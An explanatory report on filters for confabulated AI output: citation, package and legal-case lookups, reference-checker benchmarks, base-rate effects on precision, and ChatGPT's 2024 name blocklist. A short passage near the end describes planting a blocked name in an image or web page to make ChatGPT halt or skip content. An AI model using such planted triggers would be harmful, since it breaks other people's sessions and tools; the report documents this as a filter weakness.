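# Rule-based and learned filters for confabulated AI outputs, and when to block automatically

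## What is being blocked, and how a filter's mistakes are counted

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of this text is accurate, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest. It may mention a journal article nobody wrote, a software package nobody published, or a crime a real person never committed. In this report, confabulation means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Many researchers say "hallucination" instead. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies that word to content that is wrong, contradicts itself or has no reliable basis. The US standards institute, NIST, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term for false content that a system states with confidence, and also for output that departs from its input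 or contradicts the system's earlier output.

Better training has reduced these errors but not eliminated them, and there is a theoretical argument that it never will. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a proof that for any computable language model, there is some set of correct answers against which the model errs on infinitely many questions. The proof gives no error rate, so a bank or a journal can't use it to estimate how often a particular model will be wrong on the questions its users ask. It does suggest that somebody will always have to check the model's output.

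The check may be a fixed rule, such as a lookup in a library catalogue. It may also be a second model trained to score outputs for likely error, or a person or a model that reasons and searches, judging each case individually. All of these are filters in the broad sense, and any of them can block an output or flag it for attention.

### Four kinds of confabulation

Some confabulations name a thing that does not exist, such as an invented court case, research paper or software package. Cossio gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885"; no such animal existed. A filter can catch these confabulations by checking names against a list of real items, if the list is complete.

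A false statement about a real item passes that lookup. One of Cossio's sample outputs names Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon. Both the man and the event are real, but the claim linking them is false. Cossio also records a ChatGPT answer containing a false accusation of bribery against a mayor who had been the whistleblower. To catch an error like that, a filter needs a record of what the mayor did, not just a record that he exists.

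An answer can also misstate the document it is supposed to be based on. In an example from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a bank's fee schedule lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, but a chatbot using the schedule tells a customer that 23.99% is the card's transaction charge. Groundedness is whether a source text supports an answer, which is separate from whether the answer is true. An answer that repeats an error in the fee schedule is grounded but false. A true answer is ungrounded if it adds a fact from elsewhere, and AWS's check counts any new information against the answer.

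Finally, a statement can break a constraint that holds regardless of what the records contain. For example, a reference list that cites a paper published next year must be wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries for testing citation checkers, lists future dates among the errors a checker can identify without a lookup. A summary that gives someone's birth year as 1980 and then as 1975 also breaks such a constraint, because the two years cannot both be right.

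Some real errors fall into more than one of these categories. One of the fourteen error types in HALLMARK pairs a working DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article) with a title or authors that do not match it. Of 72 fake citations from published papers analysed closely for the benchmark, 79% fitted a single type. People also disagree about what counts as confabulation. Crediting a real paper to the wrong conference is an error, but human authors make it too, and when Kim, Brendel and Reizinger rescored such cases, a different checker ranked first. A vendor's claim to catch 90% of hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor lists which errors it counted.

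The word "confabulation" also has several meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same sense. Hazel Kim, Yarin Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for nearly the opposite, errors that persist through every rephrasing and sampling setting they tried. Gal co-wrote both papers. In *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, the term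 covers fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes, whether they vary or not. The broad definition at the start of this section covers all of these. A good result for "confabulation detection" in Farquhar's sense shows that a method detects unstable errors, but is little evidence that it detects a falsehood the model repeats every time.

An answer of "I don't know" falls outside the definition, because the model presents nothing as fact. When Hazel Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 said the field should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Kim's group also re-evaluated 14 existing methods and found that the detectors among them flagged admissions of uncertainty more readily than confident errors. Part of a detector's published success may therefore come from flagging answers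 that already expressed uncertainty.

### The verdict and what follows from it

How a filter reaches its verdict is separate from what happens to the output afterwards. People often confuse the two, as if a rule must block and a classifier could only advise.

A rule-based filter applies conditions that someone wrote in advance, so the same input and reference data always give the same result. One example is a registry lookup, which checks whether a named item appears in a database of real items. Another is a blocklist of names, phrases, claims or sources that trigger a block when they appear. A learned classifier is a model trained on examples to score how likely an output is to be wrong. The operator picks a threshold above which an output counts as confabulated. In case-by-case assessment, a person, or a model that reasons and searches, judges each output on its own evidence.

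An automatic block withholds or rejects an output based on the filter's verdict alone, before any review. A flag marks the output as possibly wrong and leaves the decision to someone, who may review it, publish it with a warning or ignore the flag.

Any method of identifying content can be combined with any consequence for it. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) showed this for social media in *Algorithmic content moderation*. They distinguished systems that match content against known examples from those that predict its category, and hard consequences (blocking or removal) from soft ones (flagging or downranking), and found a working system for every combination. PhotoDNA uses matching with a hard consequence, while YouTube's Content ID uses matching with a consequence they class as soft. Their example of prediction with a hard consequence is Perspective API, which predicts whether a comment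 is toxic, and their example with a soft one is Twitter's quality filter.

Amazon sells both of the less expected combinations for confabulation in one product, Bedrock Guardrails. One component checks a model's answers against a customer's own rulebook, for instance on mortgage approvals or employee benefits. It turns the rulebook into formal logic and tests whether an answer contradicts it. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the component only reports what it finds. AWS leaves it to the customer's application to serve the answer, rewrite it, ask the user for clarification or fall back on a default. A language model translates the answer's sentences into logic before the rules apply, so only the logic step is guaranteed to give the same verdict every time.

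The other component is the grounding check from the bank example, a classifier that blocks. It scores each answer for how well the source supports it, so a high score is good, the reverse of the usual convention. With the threshold at 0.7, the system withholds any answer that scores lower and shows the user a prepared message instead. The operator can turn this automatic block into a flag by switching the action from "block" to "none", which leaves the classifier unchanged. The check then reports its detection but lets the answer through. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the technical description of the check's output, lists the score, the threshold and the action as separate fields.

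A block can act at several points in the life of an output:

- Before a user sees an answer. The system has to hold the text back until the check has finished, which sits badly with chatbots that display words as they produce them. AWS warns that in this streaming mode an irrelevant answer can reach the user in full before the check marks it.
- Before a computer installs code. A programming assistant may write a command that fetches a package by name, and a check on the name can sit between the command and its execution. Once installation begins, the package's own code may already be running.
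- Before a publisher releases a document. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, as Kayoon Kim and colleagues report.

A conference has weeks for someone to look at a flagged reference, but a chatbot has perhaps a second or two. In practice, the chatbot's operator therefore chooses between blocking the text automatically and showing a warning beside it.

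### Recall, false positives and the base rate

A filter can fail by letting a confabulation through, which is a miss, or by stopping a correct output, which is a false block. Recall is the share of all confabulations that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it stops or flags. "Positive" here means "confabulated", as it does in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), a test of detectors on real conversations. Precision is the share of stopped or flagged outputs that are confabulated. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are confabulated before any filter acts.

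Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 outputs. The table shows the results for a model that is wrong 2% of the time and one that is wrong 20% of the time.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated outputs | 200 | 2,000 |
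| Correct outputs | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Confabulations caught | 180 | 1,800 |
| Confabulations missed | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs stopped | 490 | 400 |
| Precision | 27% | 82% |
| Wrong outputs among those that pass | 0.2% | 2.6% |

At the lower base rate, the filter blocks 670 outputs, 180 of which are errors, so nearly three of every four blocks hit a correct answer. At the higher base rate, the same filter is right four times out of five because there are more errors to catch and fewer correct outputs to block by mistake. But as the last row of the table shows, 2.6% of the outputs it lets through from the model that errs 20% of the time are still wrong, which is a higher error rate than the other model has with no filter at all. High precision, meaning that most blocks are justified, therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the outputs that remain.

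To reach 90% precision at the 2% base rate with the same recall, the filter could block only 20 of the 9,800 correct outputs. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, roughly one twenty-fifth of the rate assumed here.

Published test results tend to hide this because the people who build test sets usually include many errors. In the main public split of HALLMARK, 54% of the entries are confabulated. On that split, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, caught 84% of the bad citations without any search tools and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones, for a precision of about 71%. At a base rate of 2%, the same two rates give a precision of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, with 92% recall and a 16% false-positive rate, but at a 2% base rate only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

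The base rate depends partly on what one counts. After the NeurIPS conference of 2025, the detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, or 1.1%. Each paper lists dozens of references, most of them presumably sound even in the 53, so the rate per reference is far lower. The lower rate applies to a checker that tests references one at a time.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A filter that blocks everything has 100% recall and precision equal to the base rate. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, reports results for two off-the-shelf detectors that caught 97% and 98% of the confabulations, but with precision of only 31% and 28%, because they treated the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks as unsupported claims.

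A filter's measured recall also depends on how the tester counts undecided entries. HALLMARK presents a rule-based checker that leaves about one entry in seven undecided. Its recall is 82% if those entries count as passed and 99% if they are excluded. An operator who plans to block automatically has to decide what happens to such entries before either figure is useful.

Researchers prefer to compare filters by recall and false-positive rate because neither depends on the base rate, but both depend on the kinds of outputs being checked. Between HALLMARK's two public splits, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%, and most of the language models in the benchmark over-flagged genuine papers published after their training data ended. An operator who applies a false-positive rate from a benchmark of older papers to this year's submissions will underestimate the number of false blocks.

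## Checking whether a cited item exists

In a test described below, five tools that check scholarly references wrongly flagged between 28% and 75% of the genuine ones, even though a registry lookup ought to be the most dependable filter because an item either exists or doesn't. These errors arise because it is hard to turn a line of text into a query, the databases have gaps, and it is hard to decide what a failed search means.

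### From a line of text to a verdict

The first step is to find the document's reference list and split it into entries. This is easy when the author supplies a structured bibliography file. It is harder with a PDF, which mainly records where characters sit on the page, so software has to infer where one reference stops and the next begins.

Errors in extracting citations can invalidate a check of whether they exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter then audited the same papers again from their LaTeX source files and attributed the figure largely to the audit software. Its pattern for recognising DOIs captured text past the end of valid identifiers, and its extraction step found no citations in 16 of the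 50 papers. None of the 939 citations that the first audit called phantoms was fabricated. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check (0.14%), and the first audit had flagged none of those 13.

The next step is parsing, which splits each entry into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. Citation styles put these in different orders, and many reference lists also include websites, reports and software manuals that no scholarly index covers. Some tools parse with a language model, which handles odd formats better but introduces its own errors. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a test of a checker built this way, found that results varied from run to run because of the model's extraction step. A lookup that uses a language model for parsing is therefore not strictly rule-based, since the same document can get different verdicts on different runs.

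The search usually covers several databases. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool of the same name. The tool strips formatting commands from the text and searches Crossref, a registry of DOIs and their associated records, for the three best candidates. If Crossref returns nothing, the tool tries Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers. If the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100, or any field looks wrong, the tool also searches a third index, OpenAlex, and compares the author lists. It uses three indexes because none is complete. Crossref can lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex has the broadest coverage but its records vary in quality.

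Checking only whether the DOI resolves is simpler but much less effective. On the HALLMARK benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that a DOI-only check caught 22% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Only 46% of the benchmark's genuine entries had a DOI, and a fabricated entry can include a working DOI that belongs to another work.

Once the databases return candidates, the tool has to decide whether any of them is the cited work. CheckIfExist compares two titles a and b by this formula:

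similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) ÷ max(|a|, |b|)

Here lev(a, b) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. |a| and |b| are the titles' lengths. Before comparing the titles, the tool converts both to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits.

Suppose a model cites "Deep residual learning for image segmentation" when the paper it has in mind is "Deep residual learning for image recognition". The titles differ by six edits in 40 characters, so their similarity is 85%. A careful author might cite the HALLMARK paper as just "HALLMARK", without its subtitle. That citation is genuine, but it omits 52 of the full title's 60 characters, so the similarity is only 13%. No threshold on this score accepts the genuine HALLMARK citation and rejects the incorrect "segmentation" one.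 A designer can add special handling for subtitles, then for abbreviations, translated titles and other variations as they turn up.

Authors provide a second test. When the title matches by more than 80% but the authors by less than 90%, CheckIfExist computes:

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A real title with entirely wrong authors therefore scores 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the tool then subtracts another 10 to 20 points for each name that looks fabricated. Abbonato chose these weights and thresholds by testing them on valid references and known fakes, so even this rule is partly fitted to examples.

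Author matching can flag real authors and miss invented ones. In Abbonato's pseudocode, the tool's second round of searches confirms an author only if all three databases list that person, and marks every other author as potentially fabricated. If one database has no record of the paper, the tool marks every author this way. (The article's prose describes a milder rule.) In İlter's audit, nine of the 13 fabricated references attached a real work's subject to invented authors and an altered title or venue, and automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine.

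The last step is to decide whether the item exists. A search that finds nothing may mean that the item doesn't exist, that the database doesn't cover it, or that an earlier step garbled the query. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of overlooking the last two possibilities. They let GPT-5.1 make up to five searches per entry in Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv, and the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. Compared with no searches, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of genuine entries it wrongly flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. A similar setup more than tripled the false-positive rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

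Kim and colleagues' remedy is to flag a reference only when every source lacks it or a record contradicts it, and to treat absence from a single source as undecided. They also tried a two-stage version in which a rule-based checker passes only the entries it can't decide to a language model with search tools. With Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage and anything still unresolved counted as fabricated, this caught 99% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. They call these figures an upper bound because they developed the first-stage checker alongside the benchmark. Even at these rates, if 1% of references were bad, only about one in five flagged references would be bad.

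### Five tools and 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five current tools on three scholarly documents. They had verified the documents' 104 references by hand, judging 33 problematic and 71 genuine. The table gives their counts and the rates calculated from them.

| Tool | Problematic, caught | Problematic, missed | Genuine, accepted | Genuine, flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
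|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker, which searches local copies of three computer-science databases, flagged the fewest genuine references but missed nearly half the problematic ones. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were not useful on this sample. It is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

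Nearly a third of these references were bad, far more than in ordinary papers. Suppose instead that 1% are bad and RefChecker screens 10,000 references. It would catch 97 of the 100 bad ones but also flag about 5,020 of the 9,900 good ones, for a precision of 1.9%. A reviewer would have to check more than 50 flagged references, on average, to find one bad one. HalluCiteChecker would also have a precision of 1.9%, because its lower recall offsets its lower false-positive rate.

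The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. With only 71 genuine references, RefChecker's true false-positive rate could plausibly lie between 39% and 62%, though even at 39% its precision would be only about 2.5%. A larger difficulty is that "problematic" here covers wrong venues, mismatched authors and out-of-date publication status as well as invented works, so the test measures how well the tools find faulty references of every kind, not how often they label a real paper fake. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for early warning and that a person should check whatever they flag.

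*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a manual audit of computing-education papers, also found that most suspicious references were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, contained fabricated information.

### Estimating fabrication without accusing anyone

An auditor can estimate how common fabrication is without judging individual references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which together cover the sciences, social sciences and medicine.

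The researchers searched for each title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. They checked many of the remaining 4.9% by hand and found that the main causes were non-academic sources and titles the software had misread. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to remove the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Better title extraction and a second search cut it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clear match or whose title was cited by several papers. An invented title would therefore pass if enough authors had copied it.

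Some references remained unmatched after these steps, and many of them were real. The unmatched share was roughly stable from 2020 to late 2022, before chatbots were widely used, so language models can hardly have caused it. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier level as a combination of errors by their own software and ordinary sloppy referencing, and attribute only the later rise above it to language models.

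This works for a population of references but not for a single one. Suppose 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, so an unmatched reference drawn at random today has about a 29% chance (0.4 ÷ 1.4) of belonging to it. An editor can't tell from this calculation which references those are. When Zhao and colleagues later compare authors who cite non-existent work with those who don't, they give each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated instead of labeling it real or fabricated.

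By August 2025 the estimated excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The 4.9% of references that failed the first search is more than twelve times the arXiv figure, though the comparison is rough because the 4.9% pools all four collections over several years. At the arXiv rate, a filter that blocked every reference missing from the first index would block roughly eleven or twelve real references for each fabricated one, even though that index was far larger than most publishers could build. The 1.54% left after cleaning is about four times the arXiv estimate.

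The excess measure assumes that the old error level would have persisted, but a change in what people cite could make that assumption wrong. It also counts only titles that don't exist, so it misses citations that pair a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues say their total of 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025 is probably a lower bound.

They also found that the fabricated references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each, so an editor can't find them by looking for obviously bad papers. Existing review rarely removes them. Of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still there in the published journal version.

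### Audits that label individual references

In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University labeled individual references. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem, because with so many references to check, even a tiny error rate produces many of them.

The audit covered 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these contained 125.6 million references, of which the team checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical library gives each paper. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the layers of checking:

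1. The software retrieved the record behind the identifier and scored how closely it resembled the reference as printed.
2. A mismatch alone proved little, since an author or publisher may have attached the wrong number to a real paper. The mismatches went through a series of filters to remove false positives. One of the project's tools here was a language model, which separated fabrications from informally abbreviated titles.
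3. The software looked for the surviving references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated only if all four lacked it. If the work turned up under another identifier, the software recorded an ordinary reference error.

This left 4,046 references flagged as fabricated in 2,810 papers, or one in every 24,000 references checked. The team estimated its system's precision at 91%, and a critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) noted that the validation used 500 records. If 91% holds for the whole set, about 360 of some 97 million genuine references were wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of about four in a million. Registry lookups can evidently be very precise when their designers are willing to leave most suspicious-looking references unflagged.

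That precision comes with an unknown number of missed fakes. The validation estimated precision but not recall, and the audit skipped the 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper is less likely than a real one to have an identifier, so fakes may well be more common among the skipped references.

Zhao and colleagues also examined PubMed Central, and their higher estimate suggests how large the gap could be. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.013% of references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025, some twenty times higher. Part of the difference may be real works that Zhao's title search failed to match, and part is surely fabrication that Topaz's stricter audit discarded or never examined. Nobody can say how much each contributes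 without a hand-checked random sample of references. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, also told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

RefChecker flagged half the genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but its makers got quite different results. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used it to audit accepted papers at three machine-learning conferences and one security conference. RefChecker searches several bibliographic databases, then uses web search to check any references it couldn't resolve. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignored differences in venue, year or the spelling of names. Under these rules, usually fewer than 1% of references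 counted as hallucinated.

That result limits the tool's false-positive rate. If fewer than 1% of all references received the strict verdict, no more than about 1% of the genuine ones can have received it. The 51% in the earlier test must therefore have another cause, most likely a broader definition of a flag or trouble with input formats. So the same software can have a false-positive rate of about 50% or of less than 1%, depending on which of its messages the operator acts on.

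Even a small error rate per reference matters when results are counted per paper. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero found fabricated citations in only 1.1% of that year's NeurIPS papers. If a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine references, independently of one another, a paper with 50 genuine references has about a 2.6% chance of getting two or more false flags. A modest number of false positives could therefore account for a good part of a one-in-twenty figure, and a difference in definitions could account for much of the rest.

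The scan cost about $0.04 per paper in one case. At that rate, checking all 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost under $200. A conference is therefore limited by the hours people spend reviewing flags, not by the cost of computing.

### Software packages

A package registry is a much better list to check against. The standard installers for Python and JavaScript fetch public packages from PyPI and npm, so if PyPI doesn't list a name, the Python installer can't get it from there. Each name is unique and the comparison is exact, apart from small conventions about capitals and hyphens, so the lookup needs no similarity score or threshold.

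A check can still go wrong if it looks up the wrong name or searches the wrong registry. Python code that begins "import cv2" needs a package called opencv-python, so looking up "cv2" can give the wrong result. Companies deliberately keep their internal packages out of the public registry, so a check that searches only there will block them.

The best-known measurement of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the packages they recommended with lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names in total. Some of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages, so a lookup has to query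 the registry for the right language. When the team reran prompts that had led to an invented package ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, found that models with higher scores on a standard coding test tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests that current models invent them less often. A falling base rate would sharply reduce the precision of a filter like those in the table above, but it would do little harm to an exact lookup that almost never blocks a real package.

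Wrongly blocking a package also does little harm here, and correctly blocking a missing one has little benefit, because trying to install it would fail anyway. The main danger is that someone has already registered the invented name for a malicious package. The lookup would then find the package, and the filter would not block it.

### Court decisions

Legal citations also have a fairly regular format. A typical American citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, which together locate a particular decision. A checker can look up that page and compare the case name there with the one in the brief.

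A filter has to check both that a citation leads to a real item and that the item is the one named. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision that ChatGPT had made up, to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The judge found that the citation led to *J.D. v. Azar*, a real but unrelated decision of a different court. A tool that checked only whether there was a case at that volume and page would have passed the citation.

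Incomplete coverage is the main weakness in checking legal citations, as it is for scholarly papers. Federal appeals courts in the United States designate most of their decisions as unpublished. Lawyers may still cite these, often by docket number or by a number from the commercial databases Westlaw or Lexis. A free archive may not have them, so when a search there finds nothing, the case may be invented or may be available only by subscription. Zhao and colleagues list legal filings among the documents that lack a checking infrastructure comparable to that of science.

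Newer tools report more than "found" and "not found". Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs an archive of court opinions called CourtListener and in 2024 added a citation lookup intended to help catch invented cases. The tool extracts the case citations from a submitted passage and looks each one up. It reports separately when it doesn't recognise the series of reports cited, when it can't find a properly formed citation, and when a citation matches several cases. An unrecognised series may be a typing error or an invention, and either way the citation needs correcting. When a properly formed citation can't be found, the reader has reason to search Westlaw or Lexis before accusing anyone of inventing the case. The lookup covers only cases, so statutes and journal articles need a separate check.

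### Real sources cited for things they do not say

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court in London decided in June 2025, the claimant's side had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. A perfect registry lookup would have stopped only the 18 that did not exist.

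The scientific literature has the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues believe it is more common there than invented references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar point when he told Retraction Watch about the *Lancet* audit that invented references were the "tip of the iceberg" compared with real ones that a model has cited inaccurately or selectively. Neither gives a count, and a lookup can't supply one because it compares names, titles and numbers without opening the source. To catch this kind of error, a checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and a way to tell whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it.

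## Lists of known errors and sources, and rules written as logic

A registry lookup depends on a list of things that exist, while a blocklist contains names, phrases, claims or sources that have caused trouble. A blocklist filter acts when one of these appears. Gaps in a registry cause false blocks, whereas a blocklist filter misses any confabulation that nobody has listed, including those nobody has noticed yet.

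Blocklists also produce false blocks, but for a different reason. The filter matches a string of characters, which can also appear in a true statement or refer to someone else. ChatGPT's list of forbidden names blocked both true statements and statements about other people with the same names.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Others soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza did the same. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The names worked normally through OpenAI's API, the interface that programmers use, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the underlying model.

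The best-documented entry is Hood, the Australian mayor and former whistleblower whom ChatGPT had described as imprisoned for bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix this or face a defamation suit, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporter first encountered the block on Hood's name a few months later.

Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had a similar grievance but took no legal action. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) recounts that the chatbot invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set it on a student trip to Alaska that never happened, and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. OpenAI never contacted him. For more than a year, anyone who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message.

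The reasons for the other entries are less clear. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had posted in 2023 about using European privacy law to have his data deleted, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Nobody has found a complaint from Faber, a television anchor, or from Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet his name caused no error, while Turley's name was listed even though he hadn't sued.

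Ars Technica inferred that all the names came from complaints about confabulation. Techdirt called this speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI had never disputed his account, but that is weak evidence. The explanation is well supported for Hood, plausible for Turley and Scorza, and a guess for Zittrain and Faber.

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the Mayer name by mistake. Press coverage had focused on a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. He had spent his last years dealing with the consequences of a Chechen rebel's use of his name, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*. No evidence connects that history to ChatGPT's filter. OpenAI lifted the block within days of the publicity, but the other five names still produced errors when Shibu (2024) tested all six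 on 3 December for *There Are Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT. I Tried Them*.

The filter could not distinguish between people named David Mayer. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also blocked true statements about the people it was meant to protect, including the fact that Hood was a whistleblower. A false claim that identified him only as "the mayor who went to prison for bribery" would have passed, because it didn't contain his name.

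No one outside OpenAI knows how many conversations the filter ended or how many of them contained an error. But the precision of a filter that blocks every mention of a person equals the share of those mentions that are false. If the model were wrong about Turley in one answer out of 20, then 19 of every 20 blocks would suppress a correct answer.

Other people could also trigger the block on purpose. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica noted that a website owner could also add a listed name to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page. Shibu found that the error also kept the user from writing another prompt, so one hidden name could end a long session.

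### How OpenAI lists a person today

Four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2026. The report, summarised in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), gives OpenAI's own account of how a name gets onto the list:

1. A person sends a correction request through a web portal or by email, with details of the false output. OpenAI checks that the information relates to that person and nobody else.
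2. OpenAI tests whether the model produces the statement.
3. It then assesses the request individually, considering whether the requester is a public figure and whether other people share the name.
4. If the statement is inaccurate, OpenAI may try to correct it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. If that isn't possible, it adds the person's verified details, such as the name, to a blocklist. Filters then check both users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers for those details.

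OpenAI thus decides case by case whether to list someone, and only the enforcement is a rule. OpenAI makes the decision once, and the filter then applies it to every conversation, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

The first step can exclude people with common names, because OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information that it can't tie uniquely to the requester. This protects namesakes from another David Mayer incident, but it gives no remedy to a defamed person with a common name. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners criticised this gap and noted that OpenAI had supplied no figures on how many requests pass the identity check.

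OpenAI told the regulators about two newer measures. After a request to correct information about a person, it can prompt the model to search the web whenever someone asks about that person, so that the answer draws on current public sources. For public figures, it can also block a single inaccurate detail without blocking the rest of the answer. The federal regulator accepted these measures as adequate and considered the correction complaint conditionally resolved. But its investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and the regulators did not assess the later models. The ability to block a single detail also does not show that OpenAI has lifted the blocks on the five names from 2024.

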